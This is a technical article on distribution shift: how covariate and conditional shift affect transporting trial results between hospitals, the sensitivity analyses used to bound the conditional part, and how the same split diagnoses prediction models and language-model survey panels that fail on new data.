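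In the earlier analysis of the same panels, Jin and colleagues found that the covariate measure again exceeded the conditional one for most pairs, and by a wider margin than in the replication projects. Bounds of −1 and 1 gave intervals with enough coverage, but they were much wider than necessary. Bounds taken from some of the panels and applied to the rest gave much narrower intervals that still had enough coverage. Jin and colleagues suggest that recruiters who want variety seek it in characteristics they can see, so the covariates shift more than the hidden modifiers.

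The third data set uses American census records, with states as sites. It has no treatment, and the task is to forecast the share of people who earn more than $50,000 a year. Jin and Rothenhäusler include it as a stress test because nobody can say in advance what kind of shift separates one state from another. Pooling and hybrid weighting again had smaller errors than the baselines, especially for Missouri, North Carolina and Tennessee. Their intervals also had higher coverage, but it was still below 95% for several states, including California, New York and Tennessee.

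Because the samples are large, sampling error widens the intervals only slightly, so a mistake about the size of the shift directly affects their coverage. The quantity is also an average outcome, not an effect, so differences between states in the general level of wages do not cancel out.

### Does one shift strength govern covariates and outcomes?

Both methods assume that outcomes shift about as much as the covariates do, apart from sampling error and coin-toss noise. Jin and Rothenhäusler write that outcomes may have shifted more than covariates in the census results, and suggest a sensitivity analysis that uses a larger δ² for outcomes. If sampling error is negligible and outcomes shift with twice the standard deviation of covariates, a 95% interval based on the covariates would cover 67% of results.

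Some evidence supports a common shift strength. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, compared daily sales of 50 items across ten stores. For each pair of stores, they combined the covariates and the outcome into uncorrelated variables and calculated how much the average of each variable differed between the two stores. The differences were larger than sampling error would produce, but they were approximately normally distributed, as the model predicts. This test is more direct than comparing covariates alone because the variables include the outcome. They also found that some other real shifts fit the model only partly.

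The model also implies that errors are not systematically positive or negative. Jin and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kern and colleagues in which covariate adjustment gave forecasts that were right on average across many sites. Individual forecasts can still be far off, and the average error doesn't measure how far.

One weakness is that the width of the interval depends on which covariates the study records. Suppose it records four uncorrelated covariates, of which one has shifted by 0.6 standard deviations and the other three have not shifted. Then t_X is √(0.36/4) = 0.3. If the study had recorded only the first covariate, t_X would be 0.6 and the interval would be twice as wide. Under a purely random shift, no covariate is expected to move more than another, so the choice would matter only by chance. But real studies mostly record demographic variables, and there is no general reason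 why a drug's unmeasured modifiers should differ between places exactly as much as age and education do. Similarly, *Beyond Reweighting* reports in a supplementary analysis that a simpler random-effects model produces a similar pattern only if observed covariates and hidden modifiers vary between sites by comparable amounts.

Deliberate recruitment can make the measured covariate shift a poor guide to the conditional shift, in either direction. If one laboratory recruits only students and another only middle-aged people, t_X is large and the interval may be far too wide. An interval that is too narrow is more dangerous. Suppose two online panels both use quotas to match the census on age, sex and education. If these are the recorded covariates, t_X is close to zero, and the interval shrinks to almost nothing around the hybrid estimate. The panels might still differ in attentiveness, which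 nobody controlled. A forecaster would then report the most confidence where the quotas had removed the covariate differences that could have signalled a conditional shift.

A directed change can have the same result. If a recession hits the target population, the residents' ages and schooling stay the same for a while, but a job-training course may raise their earnings by much less. Changes to the experiment's materials or procedures are a further problem, since the two sites may no longer be measuring the same effect.

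Earlier experiments at the same sites can help because they show how conditional shifts compared with covariate shifts, but only if the effect of the new treatment depends on the same kinds of local differences. Jin and colleagues conclude that when recruiters have fixed the covariates and no such experiments exist, the forecaster may have to assume a limit on the conditional shift and work out the worst case.

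## How far could the answer move if the conditional part is unknown?

Statisticians call this kind of calculation a sensitivity analysis. It cannot estimate the conditional term, but it can show how large the term would have to be to change a conclusion, which is often easier to judge. The simplest version uses the identity

ATE_Q = hybrid effect + conditional term.

The forecast for the second hospital is 9.5 points, so the drug would have no average benefit there if the conditional term were −9.5. If the hospital considers the drug worth its cost only when it raises recovery by at least 5 points, a conditional term below −4.5 would change the decision. Sampling error reduces the margin further. With 1,000 patients in the first hospital's trial, the 95% confidence interval for the hybrid effect runs from about 0.2 to 18.8 points, so a conditional term of about −0.2 would make the interval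 include zero.

### Bias functions

Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, developed this idea into a method that works with weighting, outcome modelling and doubly robust estimators. For each treatment a, the analyst chooses a bias function,

u(a, x) = E_P[Y(a) | x] − E_Q[Y(a) | x],

and subtracts its average over the target's covariates from the estimated average outcome. This is source minus target, so it equals −Δ_a(x) in the earlier notation. For the effect, only the difference δ(x) = u(1, x) − u(0, x) matters. It equals τ_P(x) − τ_Q(x), so its average over the target is the conditional term with the sign reversed. The analyst does not have to name any unmeasured modifier, only to judge how much all of them together could change the effect.

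The method's first illustration used two of the ten centres in HALT-C, a trial of peginterferon for chronic hepatitis C. The outcome was the platelet count, in thousands, after nine months. The source was a centre with 94 patients, and the target was one with 92. Dahabreh and colleagues chose these two because their results differed a lot. After adjustment for chance imbalances between treated and untreated patients, the drug lowered the count by 36 in the source and 62 in the target. The doubly robust estimate of the hybrid effect was −50, which leaves a conditional term of about −12.

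They varied δ from −60 to +60. To choose this range they looked at all ten centres, whose average counts at follow-up differed by up to about 40 among treated patients and 56 among untreated ones. The estimated term of −12 is well inside the range, but so is a term of +50, which would reduce the effect to zero. (The 2019 draft puts this threshold at 25 to 30, but its own formula and estimates give about 50. A term of +32 would be enough for the 95% confidence interval to reach zero.)

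Adding or subtracting a fixed amount suits outcomes without natural limits. It works less well for recovery rates, because subtracting 40 points from a rate of 35% gives −5%, which is impossible.

### Strength times imbalance

A guess about the total bias is hard to defend, so it may be easier to discuss one suspected modifier, U. As explained earlier, if the effect is linear in U, the conditional term is the strength of the modification times the imbalance in U, averaged over the target. If, in absolute value, the strength is at most b and the imbalance is at most d, the term lies between −bd and +bd.

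Suppose that kidney disease changes the drug's effect by at most 20 points, and that its prevalence among patients of the same age differs by at most 30 percentage points between the two hospitals. The conditional term is then at most 6 points in either direction, so the second hospital's ATE is between 3.5 and 15.5 points. The prevalence of any yes-or-no characteristic can differ by at most 100 percentage points, so a single such characteristic could reduce the 9.5-point forecast to zero only if it changed the effect by at least 9.5 points.

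Sometimes the trial data include the modifier but the target data do not. The analyst can then estimate from the trial how strongly the modifier changes the effect, and has to assume only the modifier's imbalance between the trial and the target.

### Robustness values

The limits b and d depend on the units of U, which makes it hard to compare an enzyme level with, say, age. In *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, published in March 2026, Asiaee and colleagues replace them with two partial R² values. A partial R² is the share of the variation left over after accounting for X that U would explain. R²_τ refers to variation in individual effects, and R²_S to variation in S, which records the population each person belongs to. Their bound is

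|conditional term| ≤ σ × √(R²_τ × R²_S / V),

where σ is the standard deviation of individual effects after accounting for X, and V is the variance of S that X does not explain. To derive it, scale U so that its own leftover variance is 1. Its strength is then σ√R²_τ, its imbalance is √(R²_S / V), and the bound is their product. This step assumes that both strength and imbalance are the same at every x.

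The robustness value is the product of the two R² values at which the bound equals the estimated effect, B. It is V × (B/σ)². A modifier whose two R² values multiply to less than this cannot reduce the effect to zero.

With equal samples from the two hospitals, V is about 0.19. σ is harder to determine because nobody observes individual effects. If the drug never prevents a recovery, σ is about 0.33 and the robustness value is 0.015, so a modifier that explained 12% of both kinds of variation would be enough to eliminate the effect. If recovery with the drug is unrelated to recovery without it among patients of the same age, σ is about 0.67 and the robustness value is 0.004, so 6% would be enough. Asiaee and colleagues offer the second calculation as an upper bound on σ, but σ would be larger if the patients who recover with the drug tended to be the ones who would not recover without it.

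The formula also depends on the linear model. In a simulation where the strength of the modifier varied with a covariate, coverage stayed below 95% even at the largest strength tried, although the paper's abstract describes the bounds as conservative when the model is wrong.

Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, starts from the weights instead. Let w be the weights based on X, and w* the ideal weights that would also balance U. Both average 1 over the source, so

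hybrid effect − ATE_Q = E_P[(w − w*) τ] = Cov_P(w − w*, τ),

where τ is now each person's own effect. As with the covariate term, the error is a covariance between weights and effects. It depends on the correlation ρ between the two, the standard deviation of individual effects, and the share R² of the variance of the ideal weights that comes from omitting U:

|conditional term| = |ρ| × sd(τ) × √(Var(w) × R² / (1 − R²)).

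Huang's robustness value is the number that ρ² and R² would both have to equal to eliminate the effect. It ranges from 0 to 1, but on a different scale from the product of two R² values. For the second hospital, the robustness value is 0.18 if the drug never prevents a recovery, compared with 0.015 for the product.

Huang applied the method to an American job-training experiment with 16 sites. The programme raised earnings by $1,110 among 636 women in Omaha. Reweighting them to match the 5,466 women at the other 15 sites gave a forecast of $1,360, with a robustness value of 0.41. The actual average effect at those sites was $1,250, close to the forecast, but a single site is weak evidence for the method. *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) extends the same parameters to forecasts that combine several studies.

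This robustness value can mislead when the measured covariates hardly differ between populations, because Var(w) is then close to zero, which pushes the value towards 1 and makes the forecast look very secure. The reported figures imply a Var(w) of about 0.77 for Omaha. If it had been 0.01 and nothing else had changed, the robustness value would have been 0.96. But a hidden modifier that changed the weights as much as Omaha's measured covariates did would then have an R² of 0.99, which is above that value.

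Nie, Imbens and Wager (2021), in *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations*, set a limit on how much more or less common any value of the unmeasured modifier can be in the target, among people with the same covariates. They then compute the smallest and largest effects that this limit allows. They found that using the target's covariates narrows this range a lot. The ideal weights must make the source's covariates match the target's, which rules out many of the worst cases. For example, the weights can't be very large for everyone who benefits most if that would also make the weighted source older than the target.

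Huang objects that methods based on the worst proportional error in the weights can give extreme answers, because weights used to carry results between populations are often extreme already. Huang's own worst case is no less extreme, since the Omaha forecast could be wrong by about $35,000 if the correlation and the R² are both near their maximum.

### Limits on the outcomes

*Sharp Bounds*, by Asiaee and colleagues, limits how much outcomes can differ between the populations, without using the modifier. Among people with the same covariates and treatment, each outcome may be between 1/Λ and Λ times as common in the target as in the source. Outcomes given X are therefore the same in both populations when Λ = 1, while Λ = 2 allows any outcome to be from half to twice as common in the target. The bounds are "sharp" because they contain every effect that the limit allows and no others.

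The highest possible average outcome in the target comes from making high outcomes as common as the limit allows and low ones as rare as it allows. Intermediate ratios never help, because moving probability from a lower outcome to a higher one always raises the average. The ratio is therefore Λ above some threshold and 1/Λ below it. If s is the source's share of outcomes above the threshold, the new shares must add up to 1:

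sΛ + (1 − s)/Λ = 1, so s = 1/(Λ + 1).

At Λ = 2, the top third of outcomes become twice as common and the rest half as common. With real data, the calculation needs only sorting:

1. Reweight the treated patients to match the target's covariates, so that each has a share of the total weight.
2. Sort them by outcome and divide every share by Λ. This frees up 1 − 1/Λ of the total weight.
3. Give the freed weight to the patient with the highest outcome until her share is Λ times what it was originally. Continue with the next highest until no weight is left.
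4. The weighted average is now the highest possible. For the lowest, hand out the freed weight from the bottom instead.

Suppose six treated patients have equal weights and scores from 1 to 6. At Λ = 2, the two patients with the highest scores get a third of the weight each and the others get a twelfth each, which raises the average from 3.5 to 4.5. After repeating the steps for untreated patients, one gets the smallest effect by subtracting the highest untreated average from the lowest treated average, and the largest effect by subtracting the lowest untreated average from the highest treated average.

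For example, if 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients in a single covariate group recover, the effect is 20 percentage points. At Λ = 1.2, the failure rate among treated patients can rise from 40% to at most 1.2 × 40% = 48%, so their recovery rate can fall no lower than 52%. The limit on recoveries alone would allow a fall to 60/1.2 = 50%, but the failure rate would then be 50%, above its 48% limit. The same reasoning gives the other figures.

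| Λ | Treated recovery rate | Untreated recovery rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 1.1 | 56–63.6% | 36.4–44% | 12 to 27.3 points |
| 1.2 | 52–66.7% | 33.3–48% | 4 to 33.3 points |
| 1.25 | 50–68% | 32–50% | 0 to 36 points |
| 1.5 | 40–73.3% | 26.7–60% | −20 to 46.7 points |
| 2 | 30–80% | 20–70% | −40 to 60 points |

The interval first includes zero at Λ = 1.25, the tipping point. Reaching it requires the treated rate to fall by 10 points while the untreated rate rises by 10. Many real differences between populations would move both rates in the same direction. If patients in the target population were simply frailer, and both rates fell as far as Λ = 1.2 allows, the effect would still be 52 − 33.3 = 18.7 points.

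Λ limits how much outcomes change between hospitals, not how much the drug's effect changes, so the interval can be wide even when the forecast is right. Without the drug, older patients in version A of the second hospital recover as often as at the first hospital, but with it they recover less often (32% instead of 35%). This change fits within Λ = 1.1, which gives an interval of 2.9 to 16.0 points. The forecast is 9.5 points and the true effect is 7.4. In version B, older patients recover 10 points less often than at the first hospital, with or without the drug, so the forecast of 9.5 is exactly right. Yet version B requires Λ = 1.5, which gives an interval of −18.7 to 36.8 points.

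These intervals apply the limit within each age group, as the definition requires. The published algorithm sorts all the patients in an arm together, so it can move weight from one age group to another even though reweighting has already set the age mix. For the second hospital at Λ = 1.1, this would widen the interval from 2.9 to 16.0 points to 1.8 to 17.3 points. With only a few covariate groups, an analyst can avoid this by running the algorithm separately in each.

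### What the simulations found

Asiaee and colleagues tested the bounds on simulated trials with 500 participants. The hybrid effect was 2.0, and an unmeasured modifier raised the target's true effect to 2.25.

| Λ | Intervals containing the true effect | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 69% | 0.74 |
| 1.4 | 98% | 1.36 |
| 1.5 | 99% | 1.63 |
| 2 | 100% | 2.76 |
| 3 | 100% | 4.29 |

An ordinary confidence interval for the hybrid effect was 0.80 wide and contained the true effect about 70% of the time, much like the bounds at Λ = 1.2. Bounds that assumed only that outcomes fall within a limited range were 14.6 wide.

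The populations differed by more than these Λs imply. Two normal distributions with different averages have no finite Λ, because their ratio grows without limit in the tails. Even excluding the most extreme 1% of outcomes, the true ratio reached 2.3. An analyst who knew this ratio would therefore have chosen a Λ above 2 and reported a range of more than 1.3 points on either side of the forecast, when the actual conditional term was 0.25.

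For yes-or-no outcomes, the bounds were on average 61 percentage points wide at Λ = 1.5 and 98 at Λ = 2. *Sharp Bounds* does not apply its method to real data or show how to add sampling error to the bounds. The omitted-variable paper accounts for sampling error by extending each end of an ordinary confidence interval by the largest possible bias, which is simple but cautious.

### Choosing a limit

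The source's data and the target's covariates don't determine Λ, δ or the R² values. Analysts usually choose them by benchmarking. They leave out a measured covariate, see how much the weights and the estimated effect change, and ask whether a hidden modifier could plausibly be stronger than the covariate they left out.

Huang did this for each covariate in the Omaha study. If the study had missed a modifier as strong as age, the forecast of $1,360 would be about $480 too high. If it had missed one as strong as previous earnings, the forecast would be $310 too high, and for one as strong as the indicator for being Black, it would be $630 too low. A hidden modifier would therefore have to cause almost three times as much bias as age for the true effect to be zero. Huang gives no cutoff for a safe result and warns against using the figures without knowledge of the subject.

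Ratios of R² values need more care because the bias is proportional to the square root of the product of the two R² values, not to the product itself. In an invented example, Asiaee and colleagues set the robustness value at 0.04 and the product for age at 0.02, and conclude that a hidden modifier would have to be twice as strong as age to reverse the result. But a modifier exactly as strong as age could remove √(0.02/0.04), or 71%, of the estimated effect.

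For Λ, they suggest comparing the outcomes of groups such as younger and older patients within one arm of the trial. In the first hospital's trial, 30% of younger patients and 65% of older ones fail to recover with the drug, a ratio of about 2.2. That ratio would be the right benchmark only if one hospital treated only younger patients and the other only older ones. The actual difference in age mix raises the share who fail to recover with the drug from 37% to 54.5%, a ratio of about 1.5.

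The second hospital's tipping point is about 1.15, so by this standard a hidden modifier like age could easily overturn the forecast. The direct calculation is more reassuring, because the difference in age lowered the average effect by 7.5 points, and lowering it by another 7.5 would still leave a benefit of 2 points. The two results differ because the modifier in the direct calculation changes recovery in both arms as age does, whereas Λ = 1.5 also allows recovery in the two arms to move in opposite directions.

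How informative such a benchmark is depends on why researchers measured the covariates they did. A hidden modifier stronger than the measured ones would be surprising if doctors recorded everything they thought might change the drug's effect, but not if the data contain only age, sex and education because every survey asks for them. Online panels that use quotas for these three are again the worst case. A single covariate is also a poor benchmark for several hidden modifiers acting together. Huang's method helps with this by letting an analyst leave out a group of covariates at once.

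Results from other sites can be a better guide, because they reflect every hidden modifier that varies between sites. Dahabreh and colleagues recommend looking at how much effects vary between studies of similar treatments. In the welfare-to-work preprint, the true effects on employment had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across sites after reweighting. The difference between two sites would then have a standard deviation of about 8 points, so a forecast from one site to another should allow for a conditional term of about 16 points, or two standard deviations, in either direction.

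### When the range is too wide

A wide range can still settle a decision if all of it falls on the same side of the decision threshold. Suppose a cheap and harmless treatment is worth using if it helps at all. At Λ = 1.2, the group with recovery rates of 60% and 40% gains between 4 and 33.3 points, so the treatment is worth using even at the low end. If the treatment were expensive and had to add 10 points to be worth using, the same range would not settle the decision, because it includes gains below and above 10. The tipping point should therefore be the Λ at which the range reaches the decision threshold, which is often not zero.

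At Λ = 2 the interval for this group runs from −40 to 60 points, which is probably too wide to guide any decision. If experts cannot rule out shifts of that size, a more elaborate sensitivity analysis will not help. Recording a suspected modifier at both hospitals would be more useful, as would running a trial at the second one, even if the trial estimated the conditional term imprecisely.

The random-shift intervals are not based on the worst case that a limit allows, but they can still be wider than bounds that are. For the second hospital, the random-shift interval was 9.5 ± 183 points, while the bounds at Λ = 1.5 extend less than 30 points on either side of the forecast.

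## What does the same split show about prediction models that fail on new data?

Epic, an American medical-records software company, sells a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals use it. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites an evaluation that found the model performed substantially worse in practice than the company had claimed. A hospital might want to know whether its patients are harder to predict or whether the model has learned a pattern that does not hold there.

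To find out, one can replace the treatment effect with the model's loss, ℓ(f(X), Y), which measures how wrong the prediction f(X) is about the outcome Y. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the average losses among people with covariates x in the source and the target. Then

E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = (E_Q[R_P(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)]) + E_Q[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)].

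This is the identity for treatment effects with R in place of τ, and it depends on the order of the steps in the same way. Suppose the first hospital's model for predicting readmissions has an error rate of 10% for patients under 65 and 30% for older patients. At the second hospital, its error rates for the same groups are 10% and 40%. With the usual age mixes, the overall error rate is 14% at the first hospital and 31% at the second. Applying the first hospital's error rates to the second's age mix gives 24%, so the covariate term is +10 points and the conditional term is +7.

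No causal effect is involved. Each patient has one prediction and one outcome, and the hospital can observe both, so it doesn't need a randomised trial. It does need outcomes (which machine learning researchers call labels) for some patients in the target population.

A shift that changes outcomes equally with and without treatment cancels out of the CATE, but it can change a prediction model's loss. In version B of the second hospital, older patients recovered 10 points less often than at the first, with or without the drug, so the CATE was unchanged. A model predicting that no older patient recovers without the drug would be wrong about 30% of them at the first hospital and 20% at the second, so its loss would fall by 10 points. If the model instead predicted that they all recover, its loss would rise from 70% to 80%.

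A positive covariate term also does not show that the model has learned anything wrong. If every older patient at the first hospital has a 30% chance of readmission regardless of what else is in their records, no model can have an error rate below 30% for them. The second hospital would then have a higher error rate just because it has more older patients.

### Comparing losses where the populations overlap

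The hybrid error rate of 24% requires R_P(x) for every kind of patient in the target. Cai and colleagues avoid this requirement by comparing the two conditional losses on a shared distribution, S, whose density is

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is largest where both populations have many people, and zero where either has none. The increase in loss then has three parts:

E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

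For the two hospitals, 42% of the shared distribution is 65 or over, compared with 20% of the source and 70% of the target.

| What changes | Error rate before and after | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Covariates, from source to shared | 14.0% to 18.3% | +4.3 |
| Outcomes given covariates | 18.3% to 22.5% | +4.2 |
| Covariates, from shared to target | 22.5% to 31.0% | +8.5 |

With the shared distribution, the conditional part is 0.42 × 10 = 4.2 points. This falls between the results of the two orders, which are 7 points with the target's age mix and 2 with the source's.

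Suppose the second hospital has patients over 85 and the first has none. These patients have no weight in S, so their errors count only in the step from shared to target covariates. This keeps the calculation valid, but that step uses the model's losses in the target population. It therefore cannot show whether the model fails on these patients because its training data included no one like them or because their outcomes follow a different pattern.

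To estimate the shared averages, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which population a patient came from. In an evenly mixed sample, each source patient's weight is the probability that they came from the target, and each target patient's weight is the probability that they came from the source. These weights never exceed 1, whereas a density ratio can be arbitrarily large. With these weights, 1,000 patients from the first hospital give an effective sample size of about 770, compared with 390 when reweighting them to match the target.

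Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that used census data to predict whether a person had a job. They built the shifts themselves, so they knew what the answer should be. In one test, they left education out of a model trained in West Virginia and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. In the other two tests, they trained one model on people aged 25 or under and another on a sample that overrepresented that group, then applied both to the general population.

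| Training data | Source to shared | Conditional | Shared to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | 0.8 points | 6.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Only people aged 25 or under | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The method found the right kind of shift each time, with standard errors of about 1 point or less.

Cai and colleagues also used the split to explain why a popular remedy, domain-adversarial training, had failed on satellite photographs from different years and regions. This method teaches a neural network to represent images so that training and target images are hard to tell apart, but it did no better in the target than ordinary training. They used each network's internal representation as the covariates. With ordinary training, the covariate parts added up to 7.4 points and the conditional part was zero. With adversarial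 training, the covariate parts added up to 1.7 points and the conditional part was 5.3, so the total drop was almost the same. This can happen if, for example, the target has more farmland and a network that has to make the two sets look alike represents some of it as something else.

The method requires a performance measure averaged over people. Lenders often use the KS statistic instead, which is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of borrowers who default and those who don't. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) handles this by testing first for a changed mix of borrowers and then for covariate shift, and it attributes the rest of the decline in KS to the model. As with the residual in replications, this remainder includes whatever the earlier steps missed.

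### Which kind of shift is more common?

Liu, Wang and colleagues applied the three-part method to five tabular datasets from the American census and traffic records in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). They trained more than 86,000 model configurations using 22 algorithms, and called the resulting benchmark WhyShift. In 169 pairs of places or years, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Conditional shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of these pairs (the paper's introduction gives 80%).

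For example, a model that predicted income in California lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, 89% of it to conditional shift. A model of taxi journeys lost 16.1 points between New York and Bogotá, all of it to conditional shift. Covariate shift accounted for more of the loss in a comparison of New York residents in 2010 and 2017.

The 87% applies only to large drops in performance and to data with few covariates (nine in the income data and seven in the taxi data). Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most of the conditional shift. If so, measuring more variables would have changed the figure. They expect less conditional shift in image data, because people usually label an image from the image itself.

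Earlier benchmarks had made the problem look small. Typically, researchers trained a model on the largest demographic group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. Liu and colleagues compared each model with the best one trained on the target group and found little difference. This comparison also separates a model that has learned the wrong pattern from one that faces harder cases, since harder cases raise the error rate of the model trained on the target group too.

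The type of shift also affects how to choose a model. In an artificial shift from younger to older Californians, source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy across model configurations. Between California and Puerto Rico it explained 19%, so source accuracy was a poor guide to which model would be most accurate on the target population.

Newer models still show these drops. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested large pretrained models like TabPFN on data about credit, voting and lead exposure in children. Accuracy generally fell under shift, most of all for lead exposure. Models pretrained on real data tended to be more accurate in the target than those pretrained on synthetic data, but their drops were no smaller. Liu and colleagues had found the same pattern for ensembles of decision trees, which did well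 in the target mainly because they did well in the source. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) used the three-part method to divide TabPFN's losses in accuracy.

### Attributing the parts to variables and subgroups

Knowing that conditional shift caused most of a drop does not tell a hospital which part of its records to examine. Singh, Xia and colleagues, in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), divide each term among the variables. For the conditional term, let D(x) = R_Q(x) − R_P(x) be the change in loss at x. For any set of variables s, let D_s(x) be the change that would have occurred if the outcomes had shifted only in relation to those variables. The score of the set is

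v(s) = 1 − E_Q[(D_s(X) − D(X))²] / E_Q[D(X)²],

which works like R² in a regression. They then give each variable its Shapley value, the average over all orders. Suppose income alone scores 0.6, education alone 0.3 and both together 1. Income adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its share is 0.65 and education's is 0.35.

They applied this decomposition to a model that predicts readmission at a San Francisco hospital. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general but 53% for those with heart failure, mainly because of covariate shift. Nearly every variable had a different average in the two groups, so comparing averages would have helped little. The decomposition gave the most weight to two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxins and the other to mental illness and substance use in remission. Doctors there found this plausible, because over 80% of the hospital's heart-failure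 patients reported current or past substance use.

An average can also hide a large drop in one group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a model with an accuracy of 85% at one hospital and 83% at another, where some patients may fare much worse. Their method, called SHIFT, uses two rounds of tests:

1. **Where?** Test whether covariate shift or conditional shift has raised the loss by more than a chosen tolerance in any group above a chosen size. One part of the data suggests a group, and the rest tests it.
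2. **How?** For each set of variables, test whether a shift in those variables alone could account for the damage in every such group. Keep the sets that the data do not reject.

A set that survives the second round is only a candidate explanation, because with little data the tests may fail to reject wrong explanations.

When a readmission model was moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1 points. In one group, which made up 42% of the new hospital's patients, it fell by 15.4 points. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits for both kinds of shift, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test for covariate shift was no longer significant.

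The two methods gave different explanations for why a model trained in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance did worse in Louisiana. The 2024 study found that conditional shift was the main cause of the drop in performance and that income mattered most. The 2025 study found that demographic variables could explain the drop from both kinds of shift. The results may differ because the 2024 study treated age, sex and race as baseline variables, which its method cannot score.

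### Extrapolation error that looks like conditional shift

Another way to look for conditional shift is to train one model on each dataset and test each model on the other's data. But the swapped models can do badly even when the relation between covariates and outcomes is the same in both datasets. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) reports a simulation where that relation never changed, yet a score based on this kind of test rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the two sets of covariates moved apart.

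A prediction model can fail on new data even when both populations follow the same rule, because it has to extrapolate. Suppose that y = x² in both populations, but x is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the source and from 2 to 3 in the target. The straight line that best fits the source is y = x − 1/6. At x = 2.5 it predicts about 2.3, while the true value is 6.25.

Oda's alternative does not use the models' predictions at all. It trains two classifiers to guess which dataset a record came from, one using X and the other using X and Y. If the outcome helps the guess once the covariates are known, the relation has changed:

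D = prediction loss using X − prediction loss using X and Y.

The loss is cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong guesses. In theory D is zero when only the covariates have shifted, and in the simulation it stayed within 0.002 of zero. If the covariates match and 10% of people have different labels in the two datasets, D is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07.

D measures how much the relation has changed, but not how much the change worsens a particular model's predictions. It is also inconclusive when the covariates barely overlap. The first classifier can then identify the source of nearly every record, so adding the outcome improves classification little and D is small whether or not the relation has changed. Oda recommends deferring the decision in such cases.

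The three-part method also avoids the problem if its weights are correct, because it compares observed losses only on shared covariates. The model trained on people aged 25 or under had to extrapolate to everyone else, and all but 0.2 points of its drop appeared in the step from shared to target covariates.

In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) point out that conditional shift has no definite value where one population has no people. They redefine it by pairing each source point with nearby target points and comparing the outcomes of each pair. Their measure is always defined, but it compares people with different covariates. In the example of y = x², it would give an average difference of 6 even though the rule is the same in both populations. The measure suits their purpose of putting an upper limit on a model's error, but it does not show whether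 the relation between covariates and outcome has changed.

### Language models as stand-ins for consumers

Companies have begun to use language models to answer surveys in place of customers. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) apply the split to the average answer instead of the loss, with the simulated people as the source and real people as the target. A simulated panel can represent the wrong people, which they call "wrong WHO", or give the wrong answers for the right people, which they call "wrong WHAT".

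In a 2016 American election survey, 2,286 people rated the political parties from 0 to 100. The language model Falcon-40B also answered for each person, based on their characteristics, and its answers formed a synthetic panel. As an estimate of how young Democrats rate the Democratic Party, the average for the whole panel was off by 33.1 points. Reweighting the panel to resemble young Democrats reduced the error to 21.6 points. For older Republicans' rating of their own party, reweighting reduced the error from 28.8 points to 14.5. Reweighting corrected the mix of people in the panel, but Falcon's answers for those people were still wrong.

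When the synthetic panel had the same profiles as the real respondents, about 97% of the error came from conditional shift. As with online panels that use quotas, matching the profiles does not ensure that the answers match.

The error also depended on the model and the task. Falcon's estimates of how Democrats rate their own party were about 18 points too low, and GPT-4's were about 11 points too high. In a separate dataset, GPT-4.1-mini imitated 2,058 people using their earlier answers. It estimated that they would accept 43.1% of grocery offers, close to the true figure of 44.1%, but its answers tracked theirs poorly on a well-known test of faulty reasoning about probability. All these models are now old, so the size of the errors may not apply to current ones.

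Tigre and Souto earlier proposed a correction that seemed to remove 99.5% of the error for young Democrats. They now retract it, because the correction term cancels out algebraically and the estimate was mostly the average of the real answers. Their new method needs real answers from some people and a record of everyone invited to respond. They tested it by hiding some of the real answers. It worked when which answers were hidden depended only on recorded characteristics, but when this depended on the answers themselves, the estimated party ratings were off by more than 5 points.

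### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

| Remedy | Diagnosis that supports it | Result when tried |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the source data and refit the model | Covariate shift among kinds of people the source contains | Accuracy rose from 69% to 80% for the model trained on too many young people (Cai and colleagues) |
| Add a covariate | Conditional shift from a missing variable | Accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70% with education (Cai and colleagues) |
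| Collect new labels | People missing from the source, or conditional shift in a known group | Accuracy rose from 66% to 73% after sampling all ages (Cai and colleagues) |
| Retrain on target data | Conditional shift, overall or in a subgroup | The insurance model's AUC in Louisiana rose from 69.2 to 73.0 (Singh and colleagues, 2025) |

AUC is the chance, as a percentage, that the model ranks a randomly chosen person with the outcome above one without it.

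Reweighting can help only if it changes what the model learns. Shimodaira showed that a model that is already right at every x gains nothing from it. The 80% also looks high, since the model trained on new data from all ages reached only 73% on the general population. An apparent covariate shift may also be a fault in the data, like the emergency visits that two hospitals counted differently. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that reweighting fails to fix because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment.

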